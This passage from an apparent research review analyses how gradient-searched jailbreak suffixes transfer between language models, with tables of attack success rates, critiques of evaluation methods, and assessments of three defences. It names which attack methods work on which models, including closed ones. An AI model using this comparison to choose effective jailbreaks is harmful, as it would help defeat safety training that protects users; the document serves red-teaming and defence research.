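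However, many of these searches failed to find suffixes that worked even on their source models. Suffixes found on the larger Llama 2 had a mean ΔASR of only 4 points on that same model. Two of the three suffixes optimized on both Llama 2 models together produced no harmful answers from either. A suffix that doesn't work on its source model is unlikely to work elsewhere, so this part of the study mostly shows how hard it is to jailbreak these models with GCG within the 24-hour limit on each search. The results for suffixes from Vicuna are better evidence about transfer, because GCG breaks Vicuna easily.

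### Preference training and fine-tuning

Meade and colleagues noticed that transfer failed most completely on models with preference-based safety training. They compared two of these models with five that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often some of these models gave harmful answers to plain requests, averaged over five sets of requests.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without a suffix |
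|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | preference-based | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | preference-based | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | fine-tuning | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | fine-tuning | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | fine-tuning | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | fine-tuning | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | fine-tuning | 20.4% |

By this measure, the first three fine-tuned models look nearly as safe as the preference-trained ones, but they behaved very differently under attack. When GCG searched directly on DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign or Vicuna, ΔASR was high within the first few steps. On the two preference-trained models, progress was slow and varied a lot between searches.

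The most informative case is DistilLlama2, which Meade and colleagues made by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 on the chat version's replies. It learned to refuse plain harmful requests almost as consistently as the chat version but did not acquire its resistance to jailbreak suffixes found by search.

To test transfer, Meade and colleagues tried three suffixes from each of 21 source sets. Several fine-tuned models were vulnerable, especially Koala and Saferpaca, while Llama 2 and Starling showed almost no transfer. The paper plots only the best source set for each target, which makes transfer look stronger. This makes the results for Llama 2 and Starling more convincing, since even the best of about 20 source sets achieved almost nothing against them.

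The contrast doesn't prove that preference training causes the resistance. Developers who use it may also put more work and data into safety, and the study didn't vary these separately. Some models also don't fit the pattern. OpenChat-3.5 had no preference-based safety training, but the suffixes from the 2023 source sets failed on it. Suffixes worked better on GPT-3.5 than on the other closed models, although Meade and colleagues count it as preference-trained.

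The contrast affects how to read other papers' results, because they often use Vicuna as the unseen model, and Vicuna belongs to the vulnerable group. A method that raises transfer from Llama 2 to Vicuna, as ATLA did, may not improve transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2.

### How much the negative result rules out

Meade and colleagues claim that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer consistently. They don't claim that transferable suffixes are impossible, even for preference-trained models. They call a search method unreliable if most of its runs fail to find a good suffix, and transfer inconsistent if suffixes from a source set don't work on most other models. These standards are demanding, since a suffix that worked on five of twelve unseen models would count as inconsistent but would still satisfy an attacker who cared about one of those five. The finding is therefore compatible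 with Ball and colleagues' view that suffix transfer is empirically well established.

Three searches per source set are also too few to reliably detect rare successes. If one search in ten produced a suffix that worked on Llama 2, three searches would miss it 73% of the time. The study as a whole provides more evidence, because 19 of its 21 source sets excluded the smaller Llama 2, and together they produced 57 suffixes. If each suffix had a 10% chance of working on that model, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 0.25%. The average success rate across these source sets is therefore very likely below 10%, although one particular set could still do better.

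The study used only GCG, so its results don't show whether prompts from a newer search method would transfer more reliably. It scored whether replies were harmful, but didn't check whether they were useful or relevant to the request. This made the test more lenient, so the scoring can't explain the low rates.

### A check on later open models

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan published a second set of cross-model results in *Beyond Suffixes* in February 2026. They ran GCG separately on each of five open seven-billion-parameter models and tested the resulting strings on the other four, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. They mainly studied where the string is placed. They counted successes once with the string after the request, where the search had put it, and again counting a request as a success if the string worked either before or after it.

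The first number in each cell is the success rate with one attempt, and the second is the rate when either position may succeed.

| Searched on | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | | 0% / 0% | 33% / 39% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 19% / 27% | | 34% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 52% |
| Mistral | 11% / 13% | 1% / 1% | | 0% / 0% | 19% / 63% |
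| Llama 2 | 20% / 25% | 4% / 5% | 44% / 59% | | 24% / 73% |
| Vicuna | 10% / 12% | 1% / 1% | 34% / 44% | 0% / 0% | |

The results for Llama 2 agree with those of Meade and colleagues. No suffix from another model worked on it in either position, although a direct GCG search succeeded on 40% of requests. Transfer to Qwen 2.5 was almost as rare. The average transfer rate over all 20 pairs was 15% with one attempt and 26% with two.

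Nearly three quarters of that increase comes from Vicuna. The largest jump, from 24% to 73% for suffixes found on Llama 2, is more than a second attempt alone would explain, since two independent attempts at 24% would give 42%. At least 49% of the requests must have succeeded only when the string came first, so putting it first is much more effective on Vicuna.

This effect may have little to do with the search. Eddoubi and colleagues also ran searches that placed the string before the request from the start. With one attempt, strings found on each of the other four models worked on 48% to 54% of requests to Vicuna. Such similar rates suggest that Vicuna may be sensitive to almost any odd text in front of a request. The study did not test this by putting random tokens in the same position.

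It also doesn't report how often each model answers with no string. Meade and colleagues measured 8% for the same version of Vicuna, with a different judge and selection of requests, so Vicuna's baseline probably accounts for only part of the result. The transfer to Mistral is more doubtful, because much of it could consist of requests the model would have answered anyway. Zhang and Wei found that a Mistral model gave no stock refusal to 42.5% of harmful requests without a suffix, close to the highest single-attempt rate in the table.

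The table gives some independent support to the idea that resistant models make better sources. With one attempt, Llama 2's suffixes did best on DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral and came within a point of the best on Vicuna. But resistance alone doesn't make a good source. The DeepSeek model was even harder to attack directly, at 11%, yet its suffixes transferred no better on average than those of the other models.

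### An adaptive attack that averages 43%

A different kind of attack had the highest average in an independent transfer test. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared 13 jailbreak methods in *SoK* (May 2026), a benchmark separate from the 2025 survey of the same short name. They created prompts on four source models and tested them on three open targets: Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2.

| Attack | How it makes a prompt | Average success on the targets | Average transfer ratio |
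|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | handwritten template and searched suffix | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | rewording with persuasion techniques | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| PAIR | repeated rewriting by a language model | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | splitting and reassembling the request | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| CipherChat | encoding the request | 3.7% | 0.14 |

LLM-Adaptive, the method from *Simple Adaptive Attacks*, is the only one of the 13 that searches for a suffix token by token. Its lead doesn't show that searched suffixes transfer well, because each prompt also contains a long handwritten template, which the benchmark doesn't test alone. PAP uses no token search, and its average is less than eight points lower.

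The transfer ratio is an attack's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the source model, so even a weak attack can have a high ratio. For example, a prompt style that works on 5% of requests to the source and 10% of requests to the target has a ratio of 2. DrAttack has the highest ratio in the table because it rarely works on strict source models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where its direct success rate was 2.5%.

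The benchmark lists GCG, MAC and AmpleGCG in its survey of methods but doesn't test them. Xu and colleagues also report only averages over source and target models, which could hide high rates on one target and near-zero rates on another.

### Counting attempts

Giving one method more attempts than another can reverse a comparison. Suppose each of a method's prompts works with probability 10%, independently of the others, and its developers try ten per request. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A second method, which uses a single prompt that works half the time, scores 50%. The first method appears better by 15 points, although each of its prompts is only one-fifth as likely to work.

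Real attempts are rarely independent. If the ten prompts always succeed or fail together, the any-of-ten rate stays at 10%. Most real cases lie between 10% and 65%.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a judge's mistake is counted as a success. Suppose a model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of refusals. The chance of at least one false success is 2% with one attempt and 64% with 50, again assuming independence. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that researchers therefore need to validate the whole procedure, including how it selects replies, and not just the judge's accuracy on single replies.

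The ranking of two methods on Vicuna reversed when Nguyen and colleagues allowed each at most five replies per request. A method that repeatedly rewords the request had scored 64% with up to 25 replies, and a fictional-scenario template called DeepInception had scored 32% with one. Under the five-reply limit, rewording scored 16% and the template scored 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the drop in the rewording score can't be attributed to the reply limit alone.

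Llama 2 then received each plain request 100 times, at a normal randomness setting and with no jailbreak. Every request produced at least one reply without a stock refusal phrase. A stricter judge, a Qwen model that rates how specific and convincing an answer is, accepted at least one reply for 50% of requests, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. A method that counts a request as a success when any of 100 attempts works needs to beat this baseline, not the success rate for a single plain request.

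Chouldechova and colleagues found why repetition is so effective when sampling is more random. On Llama 2, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded, and a small chance is often enough to produce one success in 49 attempts.

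They suggest a fairer alternative to comparing 392 sampled replies with a single GCG suffix. A GCG search passes through hundreds of suffixes before its final one, so researchers could draw 392 of those and count GCG as successful if any works. This would also matter for transfer, since Liao and Sun found many working suffixes among those the search discards.

### The best of several searches

A GCG search makes random choices, so two runs with the same settings can give very different suffixes. Meade and colleagues measured this variation by repeating the direct attacks from the 2023 paper with three searches on each model. The table shows success on requests that the search had not used.

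| Model | 2023 result | Best of three | Average of three | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98.0% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.0% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 19.8 |

On Llama 2, the best suffix worked on 59.7% of requests, and the other two averaged 27%. A paper that reported only the best suffix would overstate the typical success rate by more than 20 points.

The bias grows with the number of searches. If success rates follow a bell curve with an average of 38% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of three searches will average about 55% and the best of ten about 69%. Two identical methods would seem to differ by 31 points if a paper reported the best of ten searches for its own method and a single search for the baseline. An attacker can legitimately run many searches and keep the best suffix, but if they choose it by its success on the target,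 they are using the target's replies and the target is no longer unseen.

Differences between laboratories are larger still. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, collected five published success rates for GCG on the same model and request set, Llama-2-7B and AdvBench:

| Paper | GCG's success on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 88% |
| Guo and colleagues | 68% |
| Liu and colleagues | 43% |
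| Zhu and colleagues | 33% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 23.7% |

These are direct attacks, so the range does not measure transfer. But a lead over GCG means little when the baseline can vary by 64 points. A method that succeeds on 60% of requests would be far ahead of GCG in the last paper and far behind it in the first. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis attribute the range mainly to randomness in the search. Differences in judges, the number of search steps and whether each request gets its own suffix probably contribute too.

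### Weak baselines and different judges

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline they hope to beat. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that their version of GCG did about as well on Llama 3.1 and Gemma as plain requests with no attack. They acknowledge that a rule for stopping unpromising searches early may have weakened it, and they warn readers to treat their method's lead as relative to this baseline. When *Claudini* compared methods at equal compute, tuning lowered GCG's loss about as much as one of the better new search rules did.

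A baseline can also be weak because it lacks something unrelated to the new idea. Yang and colleagues reported average transfer from Llama 2 of 49.9% for their method and 20.5% for GCG, but only their prompts included an instruction on how the model should begin its reply. When Xiao and colleagues later ran both methods with the same instruction in the prompt, the averages over seven unseen models were 58.8% and 52.7%, a lead of 6 points rather than 29. Both papers used requests from HarmBench and three searches per method. The result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the instruction accounted for nearly all of the gain from Llama 2.

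The choice of judge affects some methods' scores more than others'. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with a phrase check, a fine-tuned classifier and the stricter Qwen judge. The table compares direct GCG attacks with the version of AutoDAN that evolves handwritten jailbreaks.

| Attack and model | Phrase check | Classifier | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Llama 2 | 34% | 4% | 18% |
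| GCG on Vicuna | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| AutoDAN on Vicuna | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| No attack on Vicuna | 30% | 4% | 24% |

On Vicuna, AutoDAN leads GCG by 10 points on the phrase check and by 30 under the Qwen judge, but trails it by 32 under the classifier. GCG's ΔASR on Vicuna is 60, 32 or 10 points, depending on the scoring method. Under the Qwen judge, plain requests account for most of GCG's apparent success.

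The phrase check and the Qwen judge gave the most different results for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96% by the phrase check and 2.7% by the Qwen judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal, but they don't answer the request either.

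Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate their judges against independent human labels or repeat the full experiment, so the table can't show which judge is right. But it does show that comparing results from two papers with different judges isn't enough to determine which method is better. This problem probably affects transfer tests more than direct ones, because a suffix tuned to one model may only get a confused answer from another.

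### Old models as targets

Many transfer tests use GPT-3.5 to represent closed models in general. Biswas and colleagues described it as a representative of proprietary models in August 2025, more than two years after Zou and colleagues first attacked it. Direct attacks in Xu and colleagues' benchmark show how unrepresentative it had become.

| Model | Average of 13 attacks | LLM-Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
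| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 61.8% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 5% |
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 0% |

The attack that transferred best to open models failed almost completely on three of the newer closed ones, even when it could adapt to each of them. There is no obvious reason to expect a prompt made for another model to do better. Age isn't the only factor, though, because Qwen3-235B came out in 2025 and was as vulnerable as GPT-3.5. Resistance to searched suffixes also doesn't imply general robustness, because the newer closed models were still vulnerable to other attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

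Results on GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to newer closed models. Several of the largest reported gains, including those of *TAO-Attack* and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, were measured on GPT-3.5 and are much smaller on GPT-4.

### Claims and checks

Beyond these independent studies, some of the best evidence comes from researchers who tested a competitor's method as a baseline. They have little incentive to make it look good, so a favourable result is more convincing than an unfavourable one.

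SALSA trained its own version of AmpleGCG-Plus, which did well in this independent test. AmpleGCG-Plus therefore seems able to break GPT-4o when given many attempts, though neither this test nor the original one shows that a single suffix often works.

I-GCG, the method of Jia and colleagues, transferred about as well as GCG in *TAO-Attack* and in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Its direct attacks were much stronger than GCG's in *TAO-Attack*, so the lack of any clear gain in transfer is informative even though competitors reported it.

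In the table below, "not checked" means that none of the studies named in the third column tried the method's finished prompts on unseen models. Other published tests may exist. Where a claim has two figures, the second is for GCG.

| Method | Developers' claim for transfer | Independent or rival test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | up to 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, one suffix | Meade and colleagues; Eddoubi and colleagues | held up on GPT-3.5, little on GPT-4, none on Llama 2 |
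| LLM-Adaptive | not checked | Xu and colleagues | 43.4% on average over three open models |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 18% on GPT-4o, any of 200 | *SALSA* | 22% on GPT-4o, any of 100 |
| I-GCG of Jia and colleagues | not checked | *TAO-Attack*; Xiao and colleagues | about the same as GCG |
| Yang and colleagues | 49.9% against 20.5%, seven unseen models | Xiao and colleagues | 58.8% against 52.7% with equal prompts |
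| RAILS | 82.9% on GPT-3.5, any of 20 | not checked | |
| SALSA | 45% on GPT-4o, any of 100 | not checked | |
| IRIS loss with GCG | 30% against 0% on GPT-4 | not checked | |
| ATLA | 31.7% against 25.3% on GPT-3.5 | not checked | |
| *TAO-Attack* | 82% against 30% on GPT-3.5 | not checked | |
| AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues | 66.1% against 16.7% on GPT-3.5 | not checked | |
| LARGO | ahead of GCG in eight of nine pairs of open models | not checked | |
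| PiF | 97.7% on GPT-4, with queries to the target | not checked | |
| MAC | 51.3% against 46.0% on Mistral | not checked | |
| LSGM and LILA | 45.2% against 38.3% on GPT-3.5 | not checked | |
| BOSS with GCG | 68.7% against 52.7%, seven unseen models | not checked | |

The fluency methods and the search rules from image attacks have no result in the last column, so the only evidence for their gains comes from their developers' own tests. The tests of ATLA, LSGM and LILA are among the sounder ones because they average over many suffixes with one attempt each, and they show modest gains. The highest success rates on closed models are weaker evidence because they mostly come from any-of-k counts, one selected suffix or queries to the target.

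The two 2026 transfer studies, by Eddoubi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, tested transfer only to open models. The newest closed target in a transfer test of another group's method is Gemini 2 Flash, on which *TAO-Attack* measured transfer rates of 4% for I-GCG and 0% for GCG. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is newer, but Xu and colleagues only attacked it directly. None of these tests measured suffix transfer to a frontier model released in 2026.

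## Defences that aim to stop transfer

Jailbreak defences usually treat a prompt the same way wherever it came from. Three defences published in 2026 deal with transfer more directly. TrapSuffix and AnchorRep retrain a model so that suffixes found on related or unrelated models no longer work on it. The third, a safeguard built on small "draft" models, leaves the protected model unchanged and uses transfer to detect attacks. The results for all three come from their own developers.

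### Setting traps in the loss

A suffix search follows the loss, so a defender who can retrain the model can steer the search. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) pick 100 tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text and train the model to draw searches towards them. The training leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new ones, about 0.1% of the total or less.

During training, each harmful request comes with a random suffix and a copy of that suffix in which a trap token replaces an ordinary one. Write L(s) for the target loss with the plain suffix and L(t) for the loss with the trapped one. Two of the training terms are

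max(0, L(t) − L(s) + m) + (c − L(t))

where m and c are constants. The first term rewards the model for making the trapped suffix look better to a search, by a margin of at least m. The second rewards it for keeping the loss on the trapped suffix high, so that the suffix doesn't produce a harmful answer. While the margin isn't met, L(t) cancels out of the sum, and training can only make progress by raising L(s). Once the margin is met, training raises L(t). Together, the terms make the target less likely with either suffix but keep the trapped one slightly ahead.

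For example, suppose the target is a description of a teapot, and the loss is 6.0 with the plain suffix and 5.0 with the trapped one. A search would choose the trapped suffix, but the model would still produce the target less than 1% of the time.

Another term makes trap tokens look promising in the gradient that GCG uses to shortlist tokens. A further term teaches the model to answer trapped prompts harmlessly without refusing, because some attacks stop once refusals disappear. Ordinary instruction data helps preserve the model's other abilities.

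Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models, with 100 requests each. Their abstract reports an average success rate below 0.01%, but their results table gives it as the fraction 0.01, which is 1%. That figure excludes successful jailbreaks that contained a trap token, because the model's owner could trace those. With them included, the attacks drew harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%), and 109 of those answers contained a trap token. The method of Yang and colleagues has a reported success rate of 0% against the defence, yet it produced 91 of the 124 harmful answers in 300 attempts. That is still a large drop from 69% on the undefended models.

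Tracing can also flag ordinary text, because any trap token counts as a trace. On Vicuna, at least a tenth of the ordinary text samples contained a trap token.

### From a base model to its defended version

The transfer tests used suffixes generated with Yang and colleagues' method. In all three model families, suffixes found on the base model never succeeded on the defended version. Some suffixes found on the defended version still had a limited effect on the base model in some families. Du and colleagues describe transfer as near zero in both directions.

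The result for transfer from the base model to the defended models is more convincing than the result for the reverse direction. Suffixes found on the base model carried no trace, so leaving out traced successes should hardly affect the first result. Suffixes found on two of the three defended models carried traces, so the near-zero figure for transfer from defended models to the base model may omit some successes.

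Chang and colleagues and *One Leak Away* found that two versions of the same model usually share their weaknesses. TrapSuffix suggests that this shared origin helps a suffix transfer only if later training leaves the model's behaviour on harmful requests mostly unchanged. A very small adapter can change that behaviour enough to stop a suffix from working.

It is unclear how far this generalizes. The training and test requests both came from JailbreakBench's set of 100, and Du and colleagues don't describe a split between them, so the model may have learned to resist those particular requests. The traps also may not matter much. When the researchers removed any one or two of the four trap terms, GCG still failed on all 25 requests in that test, whereas it succeeded on four against the undefended model.

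They also tested whether defended models are worse source models for attacks on other models. Each cell below gives the success rate for suffixes found on the undefended model, then the rate for suffixes found on the defended version.

| Tried on | Searched on Qwen 2.5 | Searched on Llama 3 | Searched on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 6% / 2% | 10% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Gemma (7B) | 6% / 1% | 10% / 8% | 4% / 8% |
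| Qwen 2 (14B) | 3% / 4% | 16% / 6% | 2% / 2% |
| Yi 1.5 (9B) | 25% / 51% | 47% / 11% | 48% / 15% |
| *Average, open models* | 10.0% / 14.5% | 20.8% / 8.0% | 16.0% / 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% / 21% | 20% / 19% | 1% / 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% / 5% | 14% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4% / 5% | 11% / 5% | 3% / 4% |
| *Average, closed models* | 10.3% / 10.3% | 15.0% / 10.7% | 2.0% / 3.7% |

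Only Llama 3 became a worse source of attacks on both open and closed models. The open-model averages depend heavily on Yi. Without it, the average for Qwen falls from 5.0% to 2.3% instead of rising, and the average for Vicuna stays at 5.3%. The defence therefore gives little dependable protection to other people's models. Suffixes from the defended Qwen and Vicuna models did carry traces of the defence, but only someone who knows the trap tokens could recognize them.

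### Moving away from another model's representations

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations. It trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from a second, frozen model called the anchor, which usually comes from a different model family.

They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of prompts. If X holds one model's activations, with a row for each prompt, then K = XXᵀ records how strongly each pair of prompts overlaps. After centering these tables for the two models, the similarity is

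CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂) )

where tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The value runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose each model represents a prompt by a single number. For questions about tea, coffee, chess and draughts, the anchor model's numbers are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and the second model's are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both models group the drinks together and the games together, so CKA is 1. If training changes the second model's numbers to 1, −1, 1 and −1, it groups tea with chess and coffee with draughts, and CKA falls to 0.

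AnchorRep lowers CKA at a middle layer, using 30 harmful requests and no adversarial suffixes. Changing representations this way can ruin ordinary replies, so other loss terms keep the model's representations and outputs for harmless prompts close to the originals. Another term pushes the representations of harmful requests along the refusal direction.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested each defended model on about 2,000 prompts with GCG suffixes from 20 source models. Of these, 100 came from searches on the tested model itself. The researchers checked replies by hand before calculating the success rates below. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in how often the model refused harmless requests from two public test sets.

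| Model | Success before | Success after | Refusals, OR-Bench | Refusals, FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 36.02% | 1.14% | +4.1 | −8.0 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 2.87% | 0.00% | +6.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.49% | 0.43% | −7.7 | −4.4 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 1.34% | 0.00% | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 (14B) | 1.14% | 0.95% | +6.2 | +1.0 |

The improvement is large on Mistral, the only model vulnerable enough for a demanding test. The other four models started below 3%, so their low final rates are little evidence of how well the defence works. On HarmBench requests, success fell from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral but rose slightly on Qwen, from 5.4% to 6.4%. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent, since another table gives 1.1% for the defended Llama 3.

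The defence's effect on refusals of harmless requests depends on the model and the test set. Vicuna refused noticeably more of these requests. Mistral refused more of them on OR-Bench but fewer on FalseReject, so neither test set alone reliably measures this effect.

### Whether similarity was the cause

If shared representations cause transfer, transfer should increase as models' representations become more similar. Wertheizer and colleagues found this within model families, where the rank correlation between CKA, a measure of representational similarity, and transfer was 0.91. They excluded one Mistral-based model, Hermes-2, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.78. Between families, greater similarity went with slightly less transfer. The correlation was −0.34, and three other measures of similarity also gave negative values.

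The attacks' success depended much more on the target model than on its relationship to the source model. NeuralChat gave harmful answers to 60% to 82% of requests, depending on the source, while Llama 3 never exceeded 1%. NeuralChat might have answered some of these requests without a suffix.

The tests of AnchorRep's separate parts also don't establish why transfer falls. When the researchers removed only the CKA term, transfer to Mistral was still about 0%, but refusals on OR-Bench rose by 32.4 points instead of 4.1. They also report that the CKA term alone can nearly stop the attacks, but only at a strength that damages ordinary replies. Either kind of training is apparently enough to stop these suffixes. Even using the undefended model as its own anchor reduced successful attacks, although this doesn't specifically move the model away from any source model.

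Three defences not designed to stop transfer did about as well as AnchorRep on Mistral. The transfer rate was between 1.0% and 1.9% after retraining with Circuit Breakers, RepBend or CRL, compared with 1.0% for AnchorRep. A fourth such defence, RMU, left it at 33.9%. However, Circuit Breakers, RepBend and CRL turned between 10% and 34% of replies to harmless requests into gibberish, while AnchorRep did this to none.

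These results, together with the failure of base-model suffixes on TrapSuffix models, suggest that transferred suffixes are fragile. Quite different changes to how a model handles harmful requests can disable them. AnchorRep's success is therefore good evidence that retraining can stop transferred GCG suffixes with modest drawbacks, but much weaker evidence that the suffixes transferred because the models had similar representations.

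### Using small models as an early warning

A service can check a prompt before its main model answers, or check both the prompt and the answer afterwards. The later check has more information but wastes the computation used to write any answer it blocks. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose having a much smaller model write several draft answers first. An existing safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, then classifies the prompt with each draft. If the share of unsafe drafts is above a threshold, the service does not send the prompt to the main model.

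The safeguard can block an attack even if it makes the small model write unsafe drafts only some of the time. In the main tests, the small model wrote 20 drafts per prompt, and the safeguard blocked the prompt if at least four were unsafe. If each draft had an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, the safeguard would block the prompt 89% of the time. With a 1% chance per draft, it would almost never block it. These figures are illustrative, since real drafts of the same prompt aren't independent.

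Cai and colleagues tested whether prompts transfer from large models to small ones. They attacked three models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and tried the resulting prompts on six models with at most about one billion. GCG prompts transferred to the two smallest models at rates of up to 88%, but at much lower rates to some of the others. Prompts from the version of AutoDAN that evolves handwritten jailbreaks transferred at rates of up to 53%, but mostly below 20%.

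Some of this apparent transfer may not come from the suffix, since the small models might have answered the harmful request without it. GCG prompts worked on the small models about as often early in the search as late, so the search's progress on the large model made little difference. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, but a comparison with plain harmful requests would show how much the suffix adds. The distinction hardly matters for detection, because a small model that readily answers harmful requests can still give a useful warning.

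The best version of the safeguard reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but under 8% for AutoDAN, whose prompts also transferred less. The average reduction was 17.4% compared with checking the large model's finished answer, but the standard deviation was 44.7 points, so the safeguard may well be worse in some settings. Cai and colleagues give the miss rates for individual models only in a chart and don't say whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points, so the averages can't be converted into a detection rate.

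The false-alarm rate was about 2%, the same as for Llama Guard alone and well below the 12% of a perplexity filter. At 2%, a service would wrongly block 20,000 of every million harmless prompts. The prompts tested were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous would probably cause more false alarms.

### What the attackers knew

A defence can look strong if it is tested only against attackers who don't know about it. Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew between 20% and all of TrapSuffix's trap tokens. GCG failed on all 25 requests at every level of knowledge. It also failed when a fully informed attacker searched for up to 4,000 steps, although the average loss fell from 1.19 to 0.95 during the longer searches. These tests covered only GCG on Qwen, where it had succeeded on 28% of requests before the defence, so they don't show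 how well TrapSuffix would work against the stronger attacks in the study.

In AnchorRep's main transfer test, the suffixes came from searches that did not account for the defence. A separate test ran five attacks directly on each defended model, with full access to its weights. The success rate fell in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and rose in none. An attack that optimizes continuous vectors instead of text still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. All five were existing attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues did not test an attack designed around knowledge of the anchor, which they leave to future work.

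They also report a small test with more than one source model, in which none of 25 attempts succeeded. They call it an ensemble, but it used the better of two suffixes found separately, so it doesn't show whether AnchorRep withstands joint search.

The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 25 fail is (1 − p)²⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.11. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 11% at 95% confidence. A true rate of 5% would give no successes in 28% of tests of this size.

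The draft-model safeguard has the least evidence that it works against attackers who know about it. Its reported detection results come from prompts optimized against the main model alone. Cai and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would struggle because the draft and main models have different tokenizers. This argument is weak, because suffixes have often transferred between models with different tokenizers.
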